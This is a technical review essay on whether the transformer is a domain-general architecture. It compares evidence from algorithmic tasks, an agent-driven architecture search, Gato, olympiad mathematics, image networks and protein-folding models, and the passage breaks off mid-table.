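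But the specialisation could be in the weights, with one transformer trained on proteins and another on the movements of a laundry robot. Goldfeder and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as specialised because these send different inputs to different groups of weights. Someone who favours unified architectures can count the same models as a success for that approach, since each group's role is learned in training rather than set by an engineer. Goldfeder and colleagues' reply to Sutton's bitter lesson also fits a single architecture quite well. They agree that knowledge of a field becomes less useful as computation grows, but say that a protein system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

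They do reject a single architecture elsewhere in the paper, but for weaker reasons. One is that a single architecture would suggest AI stops evolving once someone finds it. That would be disappointing, but this doesn't make it false, and a design can be the best available in every field today and still be replaced later. The other is that the brain is a "system of systems", but how much its parts have in common is unsettled.

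The goal they propose instead, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", also needs a broadly useful way of learning. Such a system could learn to outperform humans at anything humans can do, and at other useful tasks, and they would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns generic knowledge from unlabelled data, and models that predict how the world will change. They therefore disagree with Hassabis mostly about whether to call such a system general, and about how much it should already be able to do before it starts on a new task.

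### Transformers tuned to one task

In July 2026, Teney, Jiang and colleagues measured how far different tasks call for different designs. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, they changed only the transformer's non-linearities, the operations that keep it from being a simple linear model. In attention, the non-linearity is softmax. In the feed-forward network, it is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smoother version of that function in many later models. Without it, the network's two matrices would be equivalent to one.

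Teney and colleagues replaced these functions with adjustable ones, each made of many short straight segments, and let training find the best shape for one task. They adjusted the weights on most of the training data and the shape on the rest, often a fifth. Several networks with different random starting weights shared the same shape, so it couldn't adapt to the quirks of one network. Then they froze the shape, discarded the weights, and trained new networks from scratch on the same task or a different one. The frozen shape is part of the architecture, so the procedure tests whether a design made for one task suits another.

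The experiments began with eight small algorithmic tasks, including adding four-digit numbers, copying a sequence, checking whether brackets balance, and solving a set of nested arithmetic problems called Mano. On addition and Mano, the tuned designs learned two to three times faster than a standard transformer, and on Mano they also made fewer mistakes on new problems. On some tasks, the standard transformer's learning speed varied with its random starting point, and the tuned designs removed most of this variation.

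The method helps transformers copy sequences longer than those they were trained on, but it does not solve the problem. A standard transformer trained on sequences of up to 10 tokens fails completely on longer ones. Teney and colleagues started from a version with better position encoding, trained its weights on lengths up to 10, and tuned its curves on lengths up to 15. Accuracy improved on sequences of 16 to 20 tokens.

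These gains mostly disappeared when Teney and colleagues used a design on another algorithmic task. Some benefit remained between closely related tasks, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order, but many of the transferred designs did worse than the standard transformer. They compared accuracy after a fixed number of training steps, 700 for addition, because several designs eventually reach a perfect score. A poor result can therefore mean only that a design learns a task slowly.

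Results differed for language and code. On simple children's stories, the tuned designs predicted the next token more accurately at 11 of 12 model sizes, but usually by less than one percentage point. In a two-layer network, for example, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 64.3%. Nearly all the benefit came from the curve in the feed-forward network, and attempts to improve on softmax failed. The gains were somewhat larger for Java and Python code than for English. When Teney and colleagues swapped designs among their seven datasets of text and code, the results changed very little.

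They conclude that the standard transformer is seldom the best design even among its close relatives, though it comes much closer for language than for algorithms. They present this as a challenge to the view, which they attribute to Goldblum and colleagues, that one architecture can be optimal for a vast range of tasks. But an architecture can be good at many tasks without being optimal for any, and that may be enough for a company that wants to maintain only one.

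Teney and colleagues call their experiments "tiny" by the standards of current language models, and they warn that the effects may vanish with more data. The networks for the algorithmic tasks had two layers. The networks in a later test on web text had up to 162 million weights, and the new curve lowered the largest one's loss from 3.72 to 3.68. The exact version of the curve nearly tripled this network's training time, but a polynomial approximation kept most of the gain and trained at almost the usual speed. They also never tuned a design on several algorithmic tasks at once. Such a design might keep much of the benefit on all of them, so it is still unknown whether specialising a design has to make it less general.

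### An AI agent's search for architectures

Four months earlier, *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (Wijaya, 2026) had found that designs are almost interchangeable across molecules, proteins and English text. Wijaya gave OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, the code for training a small transformer. The agent made one change, trained the network for five minutes, kept the change if predictions improved, and repeated this about 100 times per run. The molecules were written in SMILES, a notation in which ethanol is CCO. In some comparison runs, the agent could change only training settings such as the learning rate. In others, architectures were chosen at random. The study comprised 3,106 experiments.

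The agent chose different designs for different data. For molecules it tended to use fewer, wider layers, and for text it made all the attention heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. Wijaya compared the best designs from 13 runs and found that designs for the same kind of data resembled each other more than chance would explain (p = 0.004).

Yet using a design on a different kind of data from the one it was found for made little difference to prediction error. The table shows the change in error compared with the design the agent had found for that data, so negative numbers are improvements.

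| Design found for | Used on molecules | Used on proteins | Used on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | – | −0.08% | −0.02% |
| Proteins | −0.71% | – | +0.80% |
| Text | +0.05% | −0.15% | – |

Four of the six transplanted designs did slightly better than the native one. Wijaya infers that the designs differ because of the order in which the agent tried things, not because molecules and text need different architectures. The protein design's success on molecules supports this, since the agent had evidently missed a better design for molecules.

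On text, the agent's search reduced the error from 1.153 to 1.123 bits per byte, or 2.6%. Using the protein design on text raised the error by 0.8%, losing almost a third of that gain, while the design for molecules kept all of it. Wijaya also classifies all 41 of the agent's individual changes as universal because none worsened results on other data by more than 1%, a generous threshold when the total gains are this small.

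For molecules, the agent did better when it could adjust only the training settings than when it could also change the architecture, with an average best error of 0.581 compared with 0.586. On text, changes to the architecture produced 81% of the improvement. The protein results were too close together to tell whether changing the architecture helped.

The networks had about 8.6 million weights, making them even smaller than most of those in Teney and colleagues' test on web text, and each condition had only three to five runs per kind of data. Results after five minutes of training also don't reliably predict results after longer training. When Wijaya trained 20 designs for both five minutes and two hours, the two rankings correlated at only 0.54. Larger networks with more training might reveal differences that these experiments missed.

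### How both results can hold

Both studies found that changing the architecture improves predictions of text a little and that most such improvements carry over to other natural data. They seem to conflict only because Teney and colleagues also tested algorithmic tasks, where the right design made a large difference.

A likely reason is that each algorithmic task follows one exact rule, and a well-chosen curve can build part of that rule into the network. In addition modulo 97, for example, the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 96 + 2 gives 1, and a curve that repeats at regular intervals would suit this better than one that keeps rising. English text has no single rule of this kind because it mixes grammar, facts, arithmetic and storytelling, and a curve that helps with one may do nothing for the rest. Protein and molecule sequences are probably similar to English in this way,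 though neither study tested that explanation.

Teney and colleagues' search could produce curves that no engineer would have thought of, while Wijaya's agent mostly tried components already familiar from language models, so it may have missed highly specialised designs for proteins. Both studies also stayed within the transformer family, so they show how much its details matter but not how it compares with a completely different architecture.

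The algorithmic results are still a concern for a language model that has to handle both conversation and arithmetic. Teney and colleagues suggest that combining fluency with reliable algorithmic skill may require new architectures. But their evidence is mainly about how fast very small networks learn, and a large model has far more data and more layers to make up for an unhelpful design.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase, using a baseline of 223 million weights and several language tasks. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were usually minor, made the model larger or slower, or had been developed in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, which may have favoured the original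 design. When they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing variant, its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182.

They considered whether the original transformer was nearly perfect, but thought it more plausible that modifications often fail outside the setting where they were invented. They also observed that the changes people adopt tend to be those that help reliably across many tasks. One example is the gated feed-forward network, which multiplies two transformed copies of its input. It improved results on nearly every task in their study, and five years later Wijaya's agent rediscovered it and found that it worked for molecules, proteins and text.

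## What it means for an architecture to be domain-general

The gated feed-forward network worked for molecules, proteins and text, but each time in a new network trained on one kind of data. A chatbot that answers questions about a photograph and a recording does something different, because one trained network handles both. People call both achievements general, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the other. At least four senses of the word are in use:

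| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Trainability | Engineers can train the design in many domains and get useful results |
| Competitiveness | In each domain, the design does about as well as the best specialised one, without parts made for that domain |
| Multitasking | One set of weights performs tasks from many domains |
| Transfer | Training in one domain improves results or speeds up learning in another |

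Trainability and competitiveness are properties of an architecture, while multitasking and transfer are properties of a trained network and so depend on its data and training as well as its architecture.

The LSTM can be trained in many domains but is not competitive in all of them. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu et al., 2021) compared LSTMs with transformers on seven tasks. The LSTM did slightly better at recognising handwritten digits and at sorting small photographs into ten categories, where it got 73.6% of the photographs right and the transformer got 70.3%. But when the photographs arrived one pixel at a time, the LSTM got only 11.7% right, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while the transformer got 42%.

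A design can also be competitive without any multitasking. Researchers often train game-playing agents with the same network design for every game but separate weights for each, so no single network plays two games. Multitasking is possible without transfer. If a network used half its weights only for chess and the other half only for translation, training on chess would never improve its translations. Transfer can happen without multitasking too, since a language model retrained on weather records might learn them quickly but lose its ability to use English.

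Transfer between tasks matters most to a realist about intelligence. If a single capacity underlies translation and image recognition, training on either task should help with the other. A flexible architecture, however, could be competitive at both by learning unrelated methods.

### The MultiModel

In the month the transformer paper appeared, seven of its eight authors also published a model meant for several domains at once. *One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez et al., 2017) describes a single network, the MultiModel, trained on eight tasks: recognising objects in photographs, captioning images, transcribing speech, parsing English sentences and translating in four language directions. The MultiModel combined attention with convolutions and mixture-of-experts layers, so it was not a plain transformer. Small "modality nets" converted text, images and sound into a common form, and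 a command token such as "To-English" specified the task.

The MultiModel could handle many tasks, but it performed worse than the best systems. On the ImageNet photographs, the right label was among its top five guesses 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the best system. Its English–French translations scored 30.5 on BLEU, compared with 40.5. Kaiser and colleagues had done little tuning and expected the gaps to shrink.

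To test for transfer, they also trained the same kind of network on single tasks. The table shows the share of correct predictions, counted per token for text.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained with the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67% | 66% |
| English–German translation | 71% | 72% |
| Speech | 23% | 41% |
| Parsing | 97% | 98% |

Joint training hardly affected the two tasks with plenty of data but helped speech a great deal. Some of that improvement may have come from size, since the joint network had 240 experts in each mixture layer and the separately trained networks had 60.

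Training on photographs even seemed to improve the network's parsing. Trained on parsing alone, it got 11.7% of sentences entirely right. Adding ImageNet raised this to 12.7%, and adding all the other tasks raised it to 14.5%. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that such different tasks share "computational primitives", which would support the realist case. But the gain from ImageNet was only one percentage point, which is weak evidence, and most of the improvement came with the other tasks, several of which involve text.

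When they also removed attention from the network, accuracy fell from 76% to 72% on translation into French but stayed at 67% on ImageNet. They concluded that mixing different kinds of computation is a good way to handle many tasks. So in mid-2017 most of the transformer's designers were looking for generality in a combination of parts, of which attention was only one.

### Reusing a language model's weights

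Lu and colleagues tested transfer more directly by freezing the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained only an input layer, an output layer, the position vectors and the parameters of the rescaling steps, which together make up about 0.09% of the weights. The network therefore had to combine the parts of a picture or a protein using connections it had learned from English text. It still did about as well as fully trained transformers on the seven tasks, and Lu and colleagues concluded that language models learn computations that work for any kind of data.

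Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that much of this result depended on the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. Lu and colleagues had used the same rate for nearly every task. It suited the frozen network but was too high for one whose weights could all change. At that rate, a fully trainable GPT-2 got only 32.9% on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs. With a lower rate, Rothermel and colleagues got 77.7%.

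Rothermel and colleagues repeated four of the tasks with the best learning rate for each version. They also repaired the code for ListOps, a task made up of nested instructions such as "the maximum of 4, 3 and the minimum of 2 and 3". The code had been cutting long problems short and dropping the closing brackets.

| Version of GPT-2 | ListOps | Digits | Photographs in patches | Photographs pixel by pixel |
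|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Frozen, language weights | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| All weights trained, random start | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All weights trained, language start | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Training all the weights beat freezing on every task, so training on English had not given GPT-2 all the connections it needed for pictures. But some of the language training did transfer, since frozen language weights beat frozen random ones on all four tasks, and starting from language weights added almost six points on the pixel-by-pixel photographs.

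Some of the benefit may just come from better-scaled initial weights. Lu and colleagues built a random network whose weights had the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. It scored 37.4% on ListOps, compared with 38.4% for GPT-2's actual weights and 34.3% for ordinary random weights. But it did worse than ordinary random weights on the photographs.

They also tried to isolate the effect of the architecture by comparing frozen random transformers with frozen random LSTMs. They gave the LSTM the transformer's position vectors and shortcut connections, but it still got 43.5% on the photographs, compared with 61.7% for the transformer. The gap suggests that attention suits many kinds of data before it has learned anything, but it may depend on the learning rate. Rothermel and colleagues raised the transformer's score on the digits from 91.7% to 98.0% by tuning the learning rate, and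 they didn't retest the LSTM, which might have gained as much.

Later studies disagree about how much language training helps in other domains. For forecasting, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, cite several papers that found little benefit and several that found a large one, mostly where data was scarce or the new data differed from the old. In their own experiments with a small Qwen language model, a network with random starting weights needed 6.8 times as many training steps as one that started from language weights to reach the same accuracy. The ratio fell to 2.3 when they trained only the language model's input and output layers but still trained all of the random network.

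The researchers think text and time series share patterns such as repetition and trends. To check, they fed 1,920 Wikipedia passages to the frozen model and searched for one weighted sum of its internal numbers that would turn each passage into a realistic curve. They then matched every curve to the most similar of 10,000 real time series. The matches covered 686 different series with the model's trained weights but only 54 with random ones. So the useful structure came from training on language, not from the transformer design alone.

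Language weights can also be useful for controlling simulated robots. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that six frozen layers of the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, with small trainable parts around them, scored 76.2 on a walking task, compared with 74.0 for an earlier transformer trained for that kind of task. For vision, *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) finds that language weights don't reliably work directly, and proposes adapting them with an extra stage of "bridge training" on images with random labels. These results suggest some common structure across domains, but in most cases engineers had to adapt the network before it was useful.

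### Gato

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato, a plain transformer that DeepMind trained on 604 tasks. With the same 1.2 billion weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind turned everything into one sequence of tokens. Text became numbers from 0 to 31,999, a button press became a number below 1,024, and the force on a robot's joint became one of another 1,024 numbers. Images became patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Gato predicts the next action token from the tokens so far, a program converts that token back into a button press or a joint movement, and the new observation is added to the sequence. A recorded demonstration at the start indicates which task to do.

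On more than 450 of the 604 tasks, Gato got at least halfway from random behaviour to the level of the expert it had learned from. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games. It stacked unfamiliar blocks about as well as a published system built for that task, but its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

Reed and colleagues also trained Gato's architecture, at the same size, on Atari alone. This specialist beat the average human on 44 of 51 games. The architecture could therefore play much better than Gato did, and Gato's weaker results came from sharing its weights among so many tasks. The researchers expected a larger Gato to narrow the gap, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

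Gato had mixed results in transferring to new tasks. Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of the training of a smaller version, then trained it on each one with a limited number of demonstrations.

- On balancing a pole and on a robot assembly task, training on all the other data helped most. Training only on text and images didn't help with the pole and made the assembly results worse.
- On finding apples in a simulated 3D world, text and images did help, perhaps because the scenes looked natural.
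- On Atari boxing, a network with no previous training seemed to do best.

After training on 500 demonstrations, the full-size Gato stacked a blue block on a green one in 60% of attempts, while a network without earlier training succeeded once in 200 attempts. Gato's earlier training helped a lot, but it had included stacking red blocks on blue ones. Gato shows that one transformer can do hundreds of different tasks, and that skills carry over mainly between similar tasks.

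Even this result is only partly about transformers. Reed and colleagues write that any general sequence model could predict the next token, and that they chose a transformer "for simplicity and scalability".

### Text, images and sound in one network

Early systems that combined text and images often used a separate transformer for each, as OpenAI's CLIP did. OpenAI's DALL-E, from 2021, used a single transformer for both. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 also handles sound, and it uses only a lightweight projection to process its inputs, whereas the MultiModel used stacks of convolutions.

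Such a model can clearly do many tasks, but its range of skills doesn't show whether training on sound improved its writing. Testing that would require comparing it with a second model of the same design, trained on the same text but no sound.

Training a network on everything at once can also make it worse. In *SEAgent* (2025), an agent trained from the start to operate several computer programs did worse than agents that each specialised in one. When the researchers instead trained the specialists first, taught a single model to imitate their successes and then trained it further on all the programs, that model beat the specialists. One set of weights could therefore hold all the skills, but whether it learned them depended on the order of training.

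### The mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, gives general and specialised AI systems the same test. It has six problems worth seven points each, and contestants must write full proofs.

In 2024 the best result came from two specialised systems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how people first translated the problems into formal mathematical language. AlphaProof then searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems for 28 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others.

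A year later, a version of Google DeepMind's general-purpose Gemini model scored 35 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the 4.5-hour limit. An OpenAI model also scored 35, and the company said it was not made for the olympiad, according to the blog post *google and openai get 2025 imo gold*.

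In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a language model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored all 42 points on the maths Olympiad problems (Chen, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). Huawei also announced a perfect score, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. Deedy Das, an American investor, gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics startup Axiom Math, and all four scored 42 (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*, 2026).

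The specialised systems of 2024 were partly built from language models, as were the general systems that overtook them. AlphaProof contained a language model, and the one in AlphaGeometry 2 was based on Gemini. The general systems' success therefore doesn't establish that a unified architecture is better than specialised ones. Nearly everything else changed, including the formal language, the proof checker, the search method, the training data and the time allowed. The Himalaya Times (2025) reports that the organisers couldn't verify how much computing power the companies used in 2025. To compare architectures, someone would have to replace the transformer in one of these systems with another design and keep the rest the same.

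Scores also vary widely among language models. *MathArena* (2025) reports that the best models it tested on the 2025 problems got slightly less than 40% of the points (under 17), while a special version of Gemini got 35. In 2026, Cline's *deepseek wins imo gold on 12 cents* (2026) lists one language model with 21 points and a smaller one with 16, the same as the median student. Differences in training, size and computation can evidently matter more than whether a system is general or specialised.

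The olympiad result is evidence against the view that a system needs components designed for mathematics to perform at this level. It is weaker evidence against the need for specialised training, because Google DeepMind gave its 2025 model extra training on theorem proving, access to a selected collection of good solutions, and hints about how to approach olympiad problems. Some of the mathematical knowledge that had been in AlphaProof's formal machinery was now in the data and the instructions.

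### Where the domain knowledge goes

The same thing happens in other fields, which is one reason the word "apparent" matters in Oldenburg and colleagues' remark. An architecture can look free of assumptions about a domain because engineers have put them elsewhere.

Some domain-specific choices go into the tokeniser, the program that turns raw data into tokens. Gato's tokeniser gives small joint movements finer steps than large ones, which suits robots. For forecasting, Roger and colleagues rescale each stretch of data by its own average and spread, then divide the range from −5 to 5 into 1,024 steps. This assumes that the shape of a curve matters more than its absolute level. That is sensible for many forecasts but would be a poor choice for a thermostat, which must distinguish a room at 5 degrees from one at 25. *OmniActor* (2025) describes a later agent with a special tokeniser for the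 movements of different robot bodies.

Dividing an image into patches assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together. It is also a practical necessity, because a 128 by 128 image has 16,384 pixels, 16 times as many as the tokens Gato can process at once, but only 64 patches. Rothermel and colleagues' results suggest that patches improve accuracy. A network trained from random weights reached 77.8% accuracy with patches and 62.0% with individual pixels. The pixel version also removed the colour from the photographs, so patches don't account for the whole difference. Starting from weights trained on language improved results on the photographs only in the pixel version, or when most of the network was frozen. Perhaps training on other data helps most when the input format builds in few assumptions about images.

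Gato also passes each patch through a small convolutional block before the transformer, and adds a vector for the patch's position in the image. Lu and colleagues deliberately gave their network no information about the two-dimensional structure of images. When they also trained its position vectors on the new data, accuracy on the photographs rose from 60 to 68%, presumably because the network could then learn some of the layout.

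Data augmentation builds assumptions about a domain into the training examples. Engineers often train image networks on shifted and mirrored copies of photographs, so that the networks learn that a cat is still a cat when it moves across the frame or faces the other way. Convolutional networks already have some of the assumption about shifts built into their architecture. The assumption about mirroring doesn't hold for text, because reversing the words of a sentence usually makes it ungrammatical.

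The most specialised knowledge in a system can be in its training data. Gato learned its control tasks from recordings of specialist agents, which other researchers first had to train for each environment. Reed and colleagues found it useful to keep only attempts that reached at least 80% of the expert's score.

An architecture can still be called general when some of its parts change between domains, because those parts are small and often routine, and the layers that do most of the computation stay the same. An engineer who moves from photographs to sound writes new code to split up the input and keeps the rest. Similarly, people who believe the neocortex is general-purpose don't count its need for eyes and ears against it.

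The opposite answer is that much of the performance can come from small trained parts. When Lu and colleagues trained only the output layer of a frozen GPT-2, it classified 25% of the photographs correctly. Adapting the other small parts raised this to 68%, although they made up less than a thousandth of the weights. *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?* (2025) similarly found that a frozen language model solved visual puzzles much better with a newly trained image encoder than when it received the same scenes as text. If any amount of preparation of the input is allowed, almost every design is general, since even a single layer of weights can recognise cats if a good enough encoder comes before it.

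Both answers are reasonable because generality is a matter of degree, so designs should be compared by how much domain-specific structure they need. A transformer with patches has a built-in assumption that the pixels in each small square belong together, and it learns most other relations from data. A convolutional network has the assumption that neighbours matter built into layer after layer. The transformer is therefore more general, though less so than its shared layers are on their own. Because Gato includes a convolutional block, it doesn't strictly meet the condition of having no domain-specific parts.

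This could change as computation gets cheaper. Reed and colleagues point out that a model could use the raw bytes of any file as tokens, but say they chose their own scheme because it gave the best results at their scale and on their hardware. If a transformer that reads raw bytes learned as well as one with patches and tokenisers, the case for calling it general would be much stronger.

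## Transformers against specialised designs outside language

A design with few domain-specific parts is attractive only if it also performs well in each domain. Images, proteins, time series and tables all had strong specialised designs before transformers arrived, so comparisons in these fields can help show whether transformers are competitive or merely trainable. Most of these comparisons are confounded by differences in training data, computation or both. If a transformer trains on ten times as many photographs as its rival and scores one point higher, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from the design.

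### Images

The Google paper *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and processes them as tokens. The paper compared it mainly with ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections between layers. ResNets did better when both were trained only on ImageNet, which has over a million labelled photographs. When both were trained on about 300 million photographs from JFT, a private Google collection, the transformers did better and reached the same accuracy with a quarter to a half of the computation, on average over five test sets. Hybrids that put a transformer on top of a ResNet were slightly better than pure transformers when computation was limited, but this advantage vanished in larger models.

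Many researchers attributed the result to inductive bias. The convolutional network's assumption about neighbouring pixels helps when photographs are scarce, but with enough data a transformer can also learn relations that are difficult for a convolutional network to learn. If so, convolutional networks should fall behind as datasets grow.

The Google study compared transformers fairly with ResNets, using the same photographs for both and counting the computation, but ResNets dated from 2015 and newer convolutional networks did better. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced one called ConvNeXt and compared it with Swin, a transformer for images that restricts attention to small windows. ConvNeXt was at least as accurate as Swin models of similar size and ran slightly faster. This was still true after both had trained on a larger collection of photographs, where the transformer should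 win if the bias explanation is right. Swin was itself more like a convolutional network than earlier image transformers were, since attention within a window builds in the assumption that neighbours matter.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the prediction with far more data in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They trained convolutional networks called NFNets, designed at about the same time as the Vision Transformer, on roughly 4 billion labelled images. They then trained the networks further on ImageNet and compared them with published results for transformers. The table shows how often each network's first guess was right and how many core-hours (hours multiplied by the number of cores used) the first stage of training took on Google's AI chips.

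| Network | Design | Images in first stage | Core hours (TPU-v4) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | about 4 billion | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | about 3 billion | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | about 3 billion | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | about 3 billion | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the second stage of training raised the convolutional network's accuracy to 90.4%. These gaps are tiny, since 0.1 percentage points is 50 of the 50,000 test photographs. The NFNets also improved steadily as computation grew from 400 to 110,000 core hours, with no sign that convolution was limiting them.

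The comparison is only approximate. The transformers were trained on an earlier version of the image collection, and Smith and colleagues estimated their hours on the newer chip from speed measurements. The NFNets had been optimised for that chip. On the previous generation, the convolutional network would have needed about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints "250", apparently leaving out the thousands), compared with 210,000 and 230,000 for the two smaller transformers. Either design can therefore appear to need slightly fewer core hours, depending on the hardware. Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that transformers beat convolutional networks in a fair comparison, and that computation and data matter most for any sensibly designed network.

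A mixture of both designs had already done a little better than either alone. The network in *CoAtNet* (2021), which combines convolutional and attention layers, reached 90.88% after training on the 3-billion-image collection, using less computation than ViT-G/14. This fits the MultiModel's lesson that attention is useful but needn't be the whole network.

Later work has found much the same. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026), a comparison of vision networks for measuring trees, says in its summary of the research that modern convolutional designs recovered much of the transformer's advantage through larger filters and updated training methods. It also notes that researchers usually compare the two families on ImageNet and only occasionally on other tasks, so a tie on ImageNet may not hold elsewhere.

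A specialised design still leads at finding local features, the small distinctive points that let a program match two photographs of the same place. In *Supervision, Not Architecture* (2026), researchers retrained a convolutional network called R2D2 on the same data as their transformers, and it outperformed them. The transformers had the advantage of an extra term in the loss function. Without that term, one transformer's score on a test of estimating camera positions fell from 20.9 to 18.7, so a strictly equal comparison would probably have widened the gap. Better training signals, which used depth to match points between two views, closed part of the gap. The title suggests the researchers believe that what a network learns from mattered more than its design.

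Smith and colleagues mention that transformers have a practical advantage because engineers can use similar components for images and other kinds of data. A laboratory might reasonably choose a transformer for that reason even if a convolutional network recognised photographs equally well.

### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind published in 2021, predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence, and has several parts designed for this task. It looks up related sequences from other organisms, because amino acids that change together over evolution often touch in the folded protein. It also keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, and updates each entry using the entries that link both amino acids to a third.

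AlphaFold2's triangle operations are based on a fact of geometry. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 apart, A and C can be at most 11 apart. The operations update the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. The network still has to learn how distances constrain each other, but the design puts the relevant entries together. These operations take a lot of computation. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has a million pairs (counting both orders), and each pair has 1,000 possible third members, so one update combines a billion triples.

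One of the triangle operations is a form of attention, so both designs use attention. They differ in whether the network has a structure made for proteins or uses the plain transformer blocks of language models.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, built a protein model from plain transformer blocks. SimpleFold has no pair table, triangle updates or search for related sequences. It starts with atoms in random positions and learns to move them towards the right ones, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The largest version has 3 billion weights and relies on a frozen language model of the same size, trained on protein sequences, to represent each amino acid in context.

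The table gives average TM-scores, which measure how closely a protein's predicted overall shape matches its real one, where 1 is a perfect match. CAMEO22 has 183 proteins, and the CASP14 selection has 70 harder ones.

| Model | Made for proteins? | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | Pair table, triangles, related sequences | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| RoseTTAFold2 | Pair table, triangles, related sequences | 0.864 | 0.802 |
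| ESMFold | Pair table, triangles, protein language model | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold | Plain blocks, protein language model | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold2 on the easier set but is far behind on the harder one. However, AlphaFold2 has the related sequences as well as the triangles. ESMFold is a better comparison for testing the triangles because it keeps them but replaces the related sequences with a protein language model. SimpleFold does slightly worse than ESMFold on the easier proteins and slightly better on the harder ones, and ESMFold's score drops more between the two sets (by 0.152, compared with 0.117 for SimpleFold). This suggests that much of AlphaFold2's lead comes from the related sequences and not from its triangles.

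Even in that comparison, the models were trained on different data. SimpleFold's largest version learned from about 8.7 million structures, of which only about 160,000, or less than 2%, came from laboratory experiments. Nearly all the rest were predictions from AlphaFold2 and ESMFold. Many other folding models also learn partly from predicted structures, but Wang and colleagues used far more of them than was usual. SimpleFold shows that a plain transformer can learn much of what specialised systems have learned about proteins. It doesn't show whether a plain transformer could learn as much from the experimental structures alone, which would be a better test of the value of the specialised parts.

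Adding weights to SimpleFold helped most on the harder set, where the average score rose from 0.611 with 100 million weights to 0.712 with 1.6 billion. Going to 3 billion weights, with four times as many structures, added only 0.008. At that rate, making SimpleFold larger would not soon bring it level with AlphaFold2.

SimpleFold also relies on some knowledge of proteins built in outside its transformer blocks. During training, the researchers rotate each structure at random so the network learns to treat a protein as the same whichever way it faces. In the layers that handle individual atoms, attention reaches only nearby parts of the chain, and chemistry software supplies a reference shape for each amino acid. As with Gato, some of the domain knowledge has moved into the data and the input format.

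Generating structures from noise helps when a protein has more than one shape. Wang and colleagues compared SimpleFold with AlphaFlow, a version of AlphaFold2 adapted to produce several shapes. For proteins that change shape when they bind another molecule, SimpleFold's predictions of which parts are flexible correlated better with the real differences than AlphaFlow's did (0.64 compared with 0.46). For proteins that switch between two different folds, SimpleFold's predictions correlated less well than AlphaFlow's (0.29 compared with 0.39).

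Most leading systems still use triangles. *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) lists AlphaFold3, Boltz-2 and RosettaFold-3 among them, and reports one of the few controlled experiments on what the triangles contribute. The experiment compared three smaller-scale versions of RosettaFold-3, trained on the same data and differing only in the operations that update the pair table. The original uses triangle attention and triangle multiplication, which multiplies the entries for A–B and C–B and adds up the products over every B. The replacement is a long convolution, which mixes entries according to how far apart they are in the sequence. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how accurately the models predict local distances in 1,206 test structures.

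| Operations on the pair table | Single proteins | Where two proteins meet | Where a protein meets a small molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle multiplication and attention | 0.641 | 0.290 | 0.425 |
| Triangle multiplication and convolution | 0.644 | 0.288 | 0.425 |
| Convolution only | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.386 |

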